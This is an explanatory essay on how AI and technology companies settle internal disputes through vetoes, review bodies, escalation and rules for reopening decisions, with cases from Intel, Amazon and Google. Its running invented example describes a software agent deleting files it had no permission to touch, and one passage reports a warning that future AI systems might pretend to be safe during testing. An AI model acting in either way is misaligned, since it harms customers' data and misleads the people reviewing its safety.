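# Internal decision procedures in AI companies: veto rights, review bodies and dispute resolution

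## What an internal decision procedure settles

An internal decision procedure is the set of rules a company uses to make decisions that its own people disagree about. At an AI company, they may disagree about whether to train a more capable model, release it, sell it to a particular customer or publish the research behind it. Some of the rules are published, mainly in safety frameworks, the written policies in which AI companies state which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Others exist only in internal manuals or as habits. If a checkpoint is too rigid, it stops sound work, and people under pressure find a way around it. But the rules also have to limit who can reopen a decision and when, or the decision won't settle the disagreement.

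Suppose a company has built a software agent that can work inside a customer's computer systems without asking permission at each step. A rival released something similar last week, and the product lead wants to release the agent on Thursday. The safety team has run it through 200 simulated jobs, and in four it deleted files it had no permission to touch. The product lead thinks a fault in the test setup explains all four. The safety lead doubts that and says even one such deletion at a hospital would be too many. The company's lawyer would accept the release if the agent asked a person before every deletion. That would make the agent slower and, in the product lead's view, unsellable.

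These people disagree about a fact (what caused the deletions) and about a value (how much risk a customer should bear), and another meeting may not resolve either disagreement.

The company has a gate, a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body approves. A release committee controls this gate. The committee is a review body, a standing group that examines proposals and either decides on them or makes recommendations. If its conclusions were not binding, it would be an advisory body. Suppose the rules let the safety lead stop the release even if everyone else on the committee supports it. That power is a veto. The product lead can then take the dispute up to the chief executive, which is escalation. If the chief executive sets the veto aside, that is an override. The safety lead may then appeal, which means asking a different person or body to reconsider the decision,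 in this case a committee of the board of directors.

Suppose the board's committee sides with the safety lead. If the product lead returns a month later with 2,000 clean runs on a repaired test setup, the company has a reason to reconsider, whereas returning with the same arguments would be re-litigating the decision.

### Six questions

Anyone who writes a procedure for disputes like this one has to answer six questions:

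1. Who proposes?
2. Who supplies the evidence?
3. Who decides?
4. Who can block the decision?
5. Who can override the block?
6. Who may reopen the matter, and on what grounds?

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, gave an economic reason for having different people propose and approve decisions. They divided a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argued that organisations run by managers who bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions survive partly because they separate ratification and monitoring from initiation and implementation. The product lead is in a similar position to these managers, since the hospital, not the lead, would lose the files. But in a small organisation where one or two people hold most of the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen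 considered it efficient for those people to both propose and approve decisions, provided they also own most of the business.

The evidence reviewers receive matters as much as their authority, because they can judge only what they are given. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists ways a company can influence a board's conclusions without interfering with its vote: withholding information, overemphasising some of it, supplying it late, or hiding an important point in a long document. The paper advises boards to combine several sources of information and cross-check them.

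Management consultants tend to recommend that a single person make each decision. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* describes a scheme called RAPID, in which some people recommend, some must agree, some give input, some carry out the decision, and one person decides. Writing down the roles is easier than getting people to agree on what they mean. Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026), in *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, polled 30 partners of a global consultancy that had for years used a similar scheme, which distinguishes an "accountable" person from a "responsible" one. The partners split evenly on which of the two had the final say.

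That result should make us more cautious about judgements based only on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, scores companies partly on whether they name an owner for every key risk, have a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, and define how they make go/no-go decisions. These are sensible criteria, but a company could meet all of them on paper while its staff still disagree about who has final authority.

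A record helps here if people make it early enough. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies write down, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The outcome is added later, and if someone overrode a warning, the record includes that person's name. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the remedy. Even so, people can't easily replace an entry written before the launch with what they remember afterwards.

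Procedures differ most in spirit on the grounds for reopening a matter. Some companies pair these grounds with a "disagree and commit" norm, under which people argue before a decision and carry it out afterwards even if they lost the argument.

### Vetoes, delays and advice

An absolute veto is one that nobody can override. The safety lead in the invented case has a weaker veto, because the chief executive can set the refusal aside. Companies would find it hard to create a truly absolute veto. As Schuett and colleagues point out, senior management or the board of directors can disband an internal ethics board. If the ethics board is a separate legal entity, a contract can bind the company to its decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach, and a company may decide to pay. The contract can also set conditions for an override. One option Schuett and colleagues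 give is to let the board of directors override a decision only by the same voting majority that the ethics board reached.

A delaying veto is a power to postpone a decision for a time, or until someone meets a condition, but not to block it permanently. Britain's upper house, the House of Lords, has one. It could once veto legislation outright, and it rejected the government's budget in 1909. The Parliament Act 1911 removed the veto over almost all bills and left a power to delay them by up to two years, according to UK Parliament. A 1949 Act cut the delay to one year for most bills. The rationale, according to the Institute for Government, is that the Lords may ask the elected Commons to think again, but the Commons should ultimately get its way. In the invented company, the safety lead might have the power to hold the release for 30 days, or until the team has rerun the test. How useful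 the delay is depends on what people do with the time. If they repair the test, they could settle what caused the deletions rather than have the same argument a month later.

Under a duty to consult, a product lead must ask for a lawyer's opinion but may then ignore it. Three Bain consultants, writing in Forbes, likewise say that people with an input role may judge a proposal but not veto it. Those who must agree, such as executives responsible for legal compliance, have to sign off before the proposal moves forward. Plain advice is weaker than a duty to consult, since nobody has to ask for it. An adviser's leverage comes from being able to publish the advice or resign over it.

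Rosenbacke and colleagues count only the power to stop as control, not warning, auditing, publishing or recommending. This is a useful but strict test of a company's claims. Warnings do change some decisions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this by ranking the number of decisions that changed after a challenge above the number of stops.

A reviewer can block a release without a formal veto by delaying it. A lawyer might ask for the test logs, then for a comparison with the previous version, then for a week to read both. Each request may be reasonable, but together they can push the release past its planned date. Where silence counts as refusal, withholding a signature has the same effect. A company can reverse the default, so that a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects within ten days, but proposers then have an incentive to send reviewers more than they can read. Bain & Company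 recommends giving only a few people a veto and requiring anyone who uses it to offer an alternative or escalate to the person who decides. This rule works well against open refusals but does little about reviewers who stall without refusing.

Rank can also give someone an informal veto. Greer and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that passed up a start-up later worth more than a billion dollars. The associate who had studied the company wanted to invest, but a senior partner dominated the discussion and in effect made the decision. The partner relied on general experience of the sector more than on the data the firm had gathered.

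### The arithmetic of stacked vetoes

When reviewers make mistakes, each extra veto over a launch stops more good projects as well as more bad ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models this with reviewers who each approve a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability *p*₂. If two reviewers must both approve, the probabilities multiply, so a good project passes with probability *p*₁² and a bad one with *p*₂². With *k* reviewers the exponent is *k*.

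The figures below are illustrative and use invented error rates. Each reviewer judges independently, wrongly blocking 5% of sound launches and wrongly passing 30% of unsafe ones.

| Rule | Sound launches that pass | Unsafe launches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 30% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 85.7% | 2.7% |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 77.4% | 0.24% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 99.3% | 21.6% |
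| One reviewer, and a second if the first refuses | 99.75% | 51% |

Three vetoes reduce unsafe launches from 30% to 2.7%, but they also block about one sound launch in seven. With five vetoes, almost no unsafe launches get through, but the company blocks more than a fifth of its sound ones.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes. Let *a* be the share of projects that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good project and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one. By Sah and Stiglitz's condition, a second veto pays when

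(1 − *a*) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > *a* *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

The left side is the loss the second reviewer prevents by catching bad projects that the first one passed. The right side is the gain lost when the second reviewer refuses good ones. With the invented error rates, and nine launches in ten sound, a second veto is worthwhile once an unsafe launch costs more than about twice what a sound one earns. For a third veto the ratio must be about 6.5, and for a fifth about 65. Five vetoes therefore make sense when the risk is a disaster, but very little sense when it is a bug that costs a few refunds. The calculation treats a blocked launch as lost for good, which overstates the loss if the team can fix the product and try again.

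The last row of the table shows what happens when a proposer refused by one reviewer can appeal to another. More sound launches pass, but the share of unsafe launches that pass also rises, from 30% to 51%. Sah and Stiglitz note that as the number of reviewers who can each approve a project grows, the chance that it gets through approaches certainty, however bad it is. In the model, though, reviewers pass on only their verdicts. A second reviewer who reads the first one's reasons and demands new evidence should approve fewer than 51% of unsafe launches. An appeal against an approval has the opposite effect, because it adds another veto.

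The table leaves out the work that override rights create. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a right to intervene carries an obligation to intervene when circumstances call for it, and so a need for information. A chief executive who can override any block has to learn enough about each dispute to know when to use that power.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on one test that misses the danger 10% of the time, they will all see the same clean result and approve whenever it does. At least 10% of unsafe launches will then pass, whether the company has three reviewers or fifty. That is about forty times the share that five independent reviewers would let through. The extra vetoes may still block more sound launches, since each reviewer can have their own reason to refuse.

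Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a general result of this kind. As a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is typically below one. They studied majority votes, but the limit comes from the evidence, so it also applies to a series of vetoes. Getting past it requires more evidence. If the company in the example added a second test that also missed 10% of dangers, for unrelated reasons, and blocked any launch that failed either test, the floor on missed dangers would fall to 1%.

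Reviewers who answer to the product lead may repeat the lead's mistakes even when they have their own data. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's rule that a separate team, with its own managers and budget, must check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Blame also changes error rates. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A reviewer who is blamed for every bad launch but never for blocking a good one will soon block far more than 5% of sound launches.

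### Why AI releases are a hard case

Other companies also have disputes of this sort, but they are harder to settle at AI companies because people must make difficult value judgments with uncertain evidence. Schuett and colleagues call it extremely difficult to define what level of risk is acceptable or how fair is fair enough, and a committee can't settle those questions by running a test. They also warned in 2023 that future systems might only pretend to be safe during testing, which would mislead every reviewer who relied on the results.

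Commercial deadlines make both problems worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a laboratory that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and that the world would be no safer. They add that companies can now build systems faster than anyone can check them, so unresolved questions about one model carry over into the next.

Some releases also cannot be reversed. The company in the invented case could switch its agent off on Friday if customers began to lose files, because the agent runs on the company's own computers. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone could have kept a copy, and an appeal or a delaying veto would be useless after Thursday.

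## Amazon and Intel: committing to a decision and reopening it

Technology companies looked for ways to end internal arguments long before they released AI models. Their best-known method, "disagree and commit", has an uncertain origin. Scott McNealy, a founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was using the phrase by 1991. Some people credit Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel until 1998. Amazon made it an official leadership principle around 2010, and its chief executives have since explained in letters to shareholders how it should work.

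### Intel under Andy Grove

Grove's *High Output Management*, first published in 1983, contains the idea but not the phrase. It starts from a problem that AI companies share, which is that in a fast-changing technical business, the people with the authority to decide often know less about the technology than the people below them. New engineers have current knowledge but no rank, and their knowledge goes out of date as they are promoted.

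Grove's remedy has three stages. First, people discuss the matter freely, ignoring rank. The group then reaches a clear decision, wording it most carefully when it is controversial, because vagueness only postpones the argument. Finally, everyone involved makes an honest commitment to support the decision, even if they still think it is wrong.

If the group can't reach consensus, a senior manager may decide alone, but only after hearing all sides. Grove called it destructive to use rank any earlier. At Intel's first management training session, the trainers gave a group of managers of equal rank a real problem and sent their chairman out of the room. The managers talked in circles for about fifteen minutes without noticing. When the chairman came back and complained, they resolved the problem quickly. The demonstration had no comparison group, but it persuaded Intel to add one higher-ranking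 person to groups of peers that had to make a decision.

Grove also wanted managers to settle in advance what the decision was, when it was due, who would make it, whom they would consult, who could ratify or veto it, and who needed to be told. The book's example is a new factory in the Philippines. Intel could build a tall building beside its existing plant or a low one on cheaper land some distance away. Two construction managers and two manufacturing managers made the decision, so that neither side outnumbered the other. They chose the site beside the plant, with a limit of four storeys. Grove, who held the veto, questioned the group and ratified the decision. Everyone had known about his veto from the start, which mattered to Grove because he thought a surprise veto looks like political manoeuvring even when it is right.

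That list has no question about who may reopen a decision. Grove's diagram of the process includes a loop marked "if wrong", but he does not say in the chapter who can declare a decision wrong or on what evidence.

Accounts of how this worked at Intel differ. A former employee, writing in HuffPost in 2016, recalled that people felt safe speaking up, and quoted another Intel veteran who "always knew where things stood" there. But Quartz's *Silicon Valley’s confrontational management style started with Andy Grove* reports that Intel's style of argument, "constructive confrontation", turned into bullying at its worst, especially after Grove retired. In 2017 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told a Fortune conference that slamming a fist on the table no longer worked. These are all recollections and opinions, and none shows how often an engineer's objection changed a decision.

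### Amazon's letters

Amazon's principle "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit" gives leaders a duty to object, politely, to any decision they think is wrong, however awkward or tiring that may be. In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2024, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, added that once a team has decided, everyone must try to make the decision succeed. He ruled out hedging and "pocket-vetoing", which means killing a decision by quietly failing to act on it. A reviewer who stalls without refusing uses the same tactic. A deadline would do more to prevent this than a principle, which can only discourage it.

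Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave the fullest explanation of the "disagree and commit" rule in his letter for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. Amazon's film and television studio wanted to make a particular show. Bezos doubted that it would be interesting enough, thought it complicated to produce and disliked the business terms. The team disagreed, and Bezos wrote back at once that he still disagreed but would commit to the show and hoped it would become Amazon's most watched (the letter doesn't say whether it did). Here the boss gave way to the staff, whereas most employees encounter the rule when they have to commit to a boss's decision they disagree with. Bezos argued that the team would have lost a lot of time if it had needed to convince him rather than just get his commitment.

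In the same letter, Bezos recommended making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have, since waiting for 90% usually means being slow. He offered no data for either figure, and he made the advice conditional on a company being good at noticing and correcting its bad decisions. The percentage also doesn't show which information is missing. The invented company with the file-deleting agent might have 95% of the information it wants and still lack the one fact that matters, the cause of the four deletions.

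A year earlier, in a letter reprinted by Retail Week, Bezos divided decisions into two types according to how easily a company can reverse them. Type 1 decisions are "one-way doors", which are impossible or nearly impossible to reverse, and a company should make them slowly and after wide consultation. Type 2 decisions are "two-way doors", which individuals or small groups with good judgement can make quickly. Bezos's main worry was that large companies use the slow process for everything and so stop experimenting. In a footnote quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, he wrote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large, so few are left to study.

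AI products don't always fit one type. The invented company can switch off its agent within minutes, as with a two-way door, but that won't bring back a hospital's deleted files. The company therefore needs to ask whether it can reverse the harm as well as the launch. Someone other than the product lead should answer, because the product lead gains from the faster process.

Neither process can settle some disagreements. When two teams have different objectives, Bezos wrote, more meetings will not help, and without escalation the side with more stamina wins. His example was Amazon's decision to let outside sellers compete with it on its own product pages. Many capable employees opposed this, and the decision produced hundreds of smaller disputes, many of which had to go up to the senior team. Bezos advised escalating disagreements of this kind early.

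Amazon sometimes pursues several options at once instead of choosing between them. In Amazon's letter for 2025, Jassy described working on same-day warehouses, delivery drones and small local depots at the same time, where another company might have spent months arguing over which to pursue. This only works when the options can coexist, so it wouldn't help a company decide whether to publish a model's weights or keep them private.

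### RAPID: advice, agreement and decision

In his letters, Bezos says little about who holds which role in a dispute. Bain & Company's RAPID scheme defines these roles by separating the person who recommends, those who give input, those who must agree and the one who decides.

The person in the agree role can delay a decision but not block it, although Bain & Company calls the role a veto. The firm's current guide, *RAPID Decision Making*, gives the decider the final call if the recommender and the person who must agree cannot reconcile their views. In the invented company, the product lead would recommend, the safety lead and the lawyer would have to agree, and the chief executive would decide. The safety lead could force the chief executive to settle the dispute but could not stop the release. A company that wants a stronger safeguard for irreversible releases has to add one to the RAPID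 procedure.

Bain's evidence for the scheme is weak. Its consultants describe how British American Tobacco clarified decision roles in the 1990s, in part by telling senior executives that they could give input on the redesign but not veto it. The company then outgrew its competitors for nearly ten years. Many other things could explain that growth, and Bain sells this kind of advice.

People can also ignore the roles when it matters most. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a company that had agreed its chief executive would make a contentious decision in a room with four people. All 12 members of the executive team came to the final meeting and ignored the assigned roles.

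RAPID does not require consensus. Bain's consultants consider consensus a worthy goal but warn that requiring it for decisions leads to inaction or weak compromises. Writers on AI strategy still disagree about this. *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn’t Work in the AI Era* (Rosenthal and Zuckerman, 2026) argues that success now depends on speed. *Want to build an AI operating model?* (Wright and Goyal of IBM, 2026) counts building consensus across teams among the skills of the best AI leaders. The two positions are compatible if a company seeks consensus during the discussion but doesn't wait for it before deciding.

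### A rule for reopening decisions

In his letter for 2024, Jassy praises leaders who change their minds when they see compelling new information. A short calculation shows why new information should matter so much, and when a company should reconsider a decision without it.

Suppose someone asks a company to reconsider a decision. Let *C* be the cost of the second look, mainly the cost of delay. Let *p* be the chance that it changes the decision, and *V* the gain if it does. The company pays *C* either way and gains *V* with probability *p*, so on average it comes out ahead by *pV* − *C*. It should reconsider when

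*p* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*.

If the delay costs $0.4 million and a better decision would be worth $10 million, reopening the decision is worthwhile when the chance of changing the outcome exceeds 4%. If a better decision would be worth $200 million, it is worthwhile when that chance exceeds 0.2%.

Now suppose the losing side has no new evidence but wants the reviewers to reread the file. There is a 5% chance that the file contains a decisive point everyone missed, and reviewers who reread it carefully would find that point half the time. The first rereading has a 2.5% chance of changing the decision. If the reviewers find nothing, a missed point becomes less likely, so the next rereading has a lower chance of success. The table uses these invented figures.

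| Rereading of the same file | Chance that it changes the decision | Worth $0.4 million if *V* is $10 million? | Worth $0.4 million if *V* is $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Second | 1.3% | No | Yes |
| Third | 0.65% | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.33% | No | Yes |
| Fifth | 0.16% | No | No |

With $10 million at stake, even the first appeal does not justify a rereading. With $200 million at stake, the first four rereadings are worthwhile but the fifth is not. Higher stakes therefore justify rereading a persistent objector's case more times, but only up to a limit.

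New evidence can change the answer. Suppose a trial customer reports an unexplained deletion, and such a report is ten times as likely if the reviewers missed a real fault as if they didn't. The odds of a missed fault rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 34%. If a second review still finds the fault half the time, *p* is about 17%. A review that costs $0.4 million now has an expected gain of $1.7 million, even at the lower stakes.

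A company will rarely know these numbers, and the people who lost the argument will guess a higher *p* than the people who won it. The rule is still useful because it requires an objector to say what has changed in the evidence or the stakes. *V* should include losses to outsiders, such as the hospital. It is usually small when the company can fully reverse the decision later. *C* should include lost effort as well as lost days, because staff who expect every decision to be reopened will put less effort into carrying any of them out.

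### Why the original decision-makers are poor judges

People tend to be poor judges of a failing project they chose themselves. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by having 240 business students play a company's financial executive. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups averaged roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

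The students were handling imaginary money, and a real executive might have good reasons to keep funding a weak division. But all the students who received bad news saw the same results, and those who had made the original choice invested more. A company that asks the original decision-maker to estimate *p* should therefore expect the estimate to be too low.

Grove found a way around this in 1985, when Intel was losing money on memory chips, the product that had built the company. As Rework's *Leadership Styles of Legends* retells it, Grove asked Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore said a new chief executive would get out of memory chips. Grove proposed that they do it themselves, and they did. The question made them look at the evidence they already had as if they had no past choice to defend.

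A company can also set the grounds for stopping a project before anyone has a failure to defend. In *Decide How It Ends*, Brown (2026) proposes that the sponsor of an AI project sign a "stop rule" when asking for the money. The rule specifies a measurable result, a date and the person who can end the project. Brown objects that with ordinary review gates, companies often set the criteria after committing the money, and sponsors sit on the committees that review their own projects. Authority is often unclear too. In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior AI executives that Brown cites, only 18% said they had full control over decisions about AI investment.

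AI tools may reduce the work needed to reverse a decision. Jassy's letter for 2025 describes how the team behind Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, concluded that it needed a completely different engine. Jassy estimated that such a rebuild would normally take 40 people about a year. Six engineers using Amazon's own AI coding service did it in 76 days, or about one and a quarter person-years. Amazon sells the coding tool and the 40 person-years is its own estimate, but even a much smaller saving would make some software decisions practical to reverse when they weren't before. Faster coding wouldn't help with decisions that are irreversible for other reasons, such as publishing a model's weights.

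### When the dissenter is right about safety

Greg Ballard, a technology executive, praised the "disagree and commit kind of person" in a 2006 talk published by STVP, Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme. Ballard said such people will succeed "almost no matter whether you were right or wrong on the discussion". That is reasonable for a choice between two marketing plans, but in a dispute about safety or ethics it means a company may promote the engineer who dropped a correct warning over the one who kept repeating it.

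Defenders of the rule reply that it binds people only after a fair hearing. Grove's process began with free discussion, and Amazon requires its staff to object when they disagree. In a podcast published by Amazon, Jassy said this requirement applies to employees at every level. If people do speak up, the rule should bring out more warnings than a culture where everyone is polite and complains afterwards.

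Some experimental evidence supports this. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared groups that sought consensus with groups that had to argue, either against a devil's advocate or over two opposing plans. The groups that argued made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decisions more readily. Open dissent may therefore improve a decision while making it harder for people to commit to it.

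It is also hard to tell whether a hearing was fair, because people can feel heard without having any influence. *Open Decision-Making*, a management guide hosted by Stanford, recommends broad consultation partly because people who were consulted feel better about a decision, even one that goes against their advice. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which researchers set work goals for students and asked some for their views beforehand, some only after fixing the goal, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke, so a company's staff could rate its hearings as fair even if the hearings changed nothing.

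Grove noticed that junior people hold back because they don't want a senior manager to overrule them in front of their colleagues. A rule that binds everyone who had the chance to speak can therefore be unfair to those who were afraid to object. Managers can reduce this problem by collecting written objections before the meeting and recording the answers.

Even a perfect hearing doesn't settle how far the people who lose an argument are obliged to support the decision. Bezos risked very little by committing to a television show, and Amazon would have borne most of the loss if the show had failed. A safety lead who loses the argument about the file-deleting agent has to help expose hospitals to a risk they didn't choose. Bezos also assumed that nobody can know the answer for sure by the time people commit, but in a safety dispute, another week of testing might provide it.

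The company can reasonably ask the safety lead not to sabotage the launch or reargue it at every meeting. But the safety lead should keep looking for faults, because evidence of them could justify reopening the decision. Jassy's ban on hedging could easily discourage this checking. The company could have both sides agree, before the launch, on a result that would reopen the decision, such as one unauthorised deletion in the first 1,000 real jobs, and name the person who must then switch the agent off.

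## Google: reviews of research, contracts and launches

"Disagree and commit" assumes that staff can object before a decision is made, but most of Google's staff had no such chance with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. They learned of Google's part in it from internal posts and a Gizmodo report in March 2018, when the work was already under way. By early April more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

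No rule gave employees a veto over contracts. They came close to having one by making this contract difficult for Google to keep, but they could do that only after Google had signed it.

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: weapons and other technology mainly meant to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Staff had asked for a broader pledge, and people could argue about whether this one would have ruled out Project Maven, whose software analysed video but did not fire weapons.

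### How Google applied the principles

Somebody then had to decide whether a given project broke the principles. In December 2018 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described a review process with three levels. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, and its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technical questions. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including any that affected several products. All of these people worked for the company. (Google announced a council of outsiders in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later.)

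The process covered new projects, products and deals, and Google encouraged teams to consider for themselves whether the principles affected their work. A project whose leader saw no problem could therefore be well advanced before a reviewer looked at it.

Walker counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. He gave one clear example of a block, though it only postponed Google's sale of a general-purpose face recognition service. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had also turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Staff had discussed the request for weeks and feared that the system would perpetuate racial and gender bias.

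The number of reviews grew, and BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that the responsible innovation team did more than 500 in 2023. The team had about 30 people, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news report from January 2024, so each member would have averaged roughly one review every three weeks. These totals don't separate the projects that reviewers stopped, changed or approved unchanged, so it is hard to tell how much the process constrained anybody.

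That January the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left the role, and Google split the team. A company spokesperson said 10% of the staff (three of 30 people) would stay where they were and the rest had moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

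### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. They did not say who had approved the change or whether Google had consulted its staff. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to WIRED that Google had dropped the commitment without input from its employees or the public.

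Hassabis and Manyika did cite changed circumstances, so they were doing more than reopening a settled decision. The problem is that the executives whom the pledge restrained could also end it. Pichai had written in 2018 that Google would adapt its approach as it learned, but he didn't specify who would decide or what they would have to show.

Removing the prohibitions also made it harder for reviewers to object to a project. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, gives the core test as whether a project's likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google had used a similar test since 2018, but alongside the prohibitions. Without them, a reviewer can no longer point to a specific prohibition and has to win an argument about the size of the benefits, usually against people who know the project better.

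In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter, later reported by TIME, urging the laboratory's leaders to end military customers' access to its technology and to set up a governance body to prevent such access in future.

After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for lethal weapons with no human in the loop, Google became one of the companies that made a deal with the department instead, in April 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. Turner had lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, tried to make signing more difficult internally, and proposed a framework that Turner says nobody evaluated. Turner also says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that Google then quietly signed.

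This account comes only from Turner, who left over the matter, and it describes lunches and messages. Turner was looking for someone with enough influence to change the decision, as the Maven protesters had in 2018. Eight years later, an employee who objected to a contract still had to improvise.

### The paper on large language models

A company that employs scientists also decides which of their findings to release, which can lead to disputes. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several others. The paper argued that training very large language models uses a great deal of energy, that nobody can properly document the biases in so much text scraped from the internet, and that fluent output misleads readers into assuming a mind produced it. Google was building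 its own large language models at the time.

Google required its researchers to get internal approval before sending a paper to a journal or conference. In October, Gebru and her co-authors got approval and submitted their paper to a conference. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She later wrote that managers offered to have a confidential document read to her but did not tell her who had contributed to it.

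Gebru then said she would take her name off the paper if Google identified the people behind the feedback and agreed on a fairer process, and would otherwise work out a date for leaving. She also emailed an internal group, criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities and advising colleagues to stop putting effort into its diversity programmes. On 2 December Kacholia wrote that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions. She accepted what she called Gebru's resignation and made it effective immediately because of the email to the group.

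Google says that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says that Google fired her. They agree on most of the events: she set conditions, Google rejected them, and Google chose her departure date. Gebru had expected to discuss a date after a holiday, so at the very least Google made a possible departure immediate.

They also disagree about the review. Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said a cross-functional team examined it after submission and found that it ignored relevant research, such as work on making large models more efficient and less biased. In an open letter, Google employees replied that nearly half of all papers entered the approval system with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that internal reviewers had always checked his papers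 for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

If that is right, papers normally passed Google's review, and managers then blocked one. Managers can choose when to enforce a two-week rule that usually goes unenforced. The objection about missing research may have been fair, but authors can usually fix a gap like that by adding references and a few paragraphs, and Google asked for a withdrawal instead. Dean described no way to appeal to another person or body, and Gebru's only leverage was her own job.

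More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Pichai apologised for the way her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. That December, Reuters reported that Google had also added a review for "sensitive topics" earlier in the year that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. Lawyers and publicists have good reasons to read a paper before it appears, but they are poorly placed to judge whether its criticism of the company's products is correct.

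Google announced changes on 19 February 2021, the same day it fired Mitchell, whom it accused of taking confidential files. CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* reported from a memo by Dean that human resources staff would review "sensitive" exits. Google would more than double its employee retention staff and count diversity in the performance evaluations of vice-presidents and above. At a staff meeting, research executives also promised to introduce new procedures before July for reviewing scientists' work, according to The Star's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021), a Reuters report based on a recording. An exit review adds a check on dismissals and may delay them, but it gives an author no way to contest a paper's rejection.

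### The paper on chip design

Google handled a later research dispute more formally. In June 2021 *Nature* published a paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google on software that learns to lay out the components of a computer chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, worked with colleagues on a rebuttal arguing that older methods did as well or better. One of these was simulated annealing, in which a program tries random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse.

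A committee inside Google examined the draft. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean to their critics, the committee concluded that the draft's experiments did not support its claims and noted that others had independently reproduced the original results. Google refused permission to publish the draft. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president in the research division, told the New York Times that the company had thoroughly vetted the *Nature* paper and that the rebuttal had not met its standards. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

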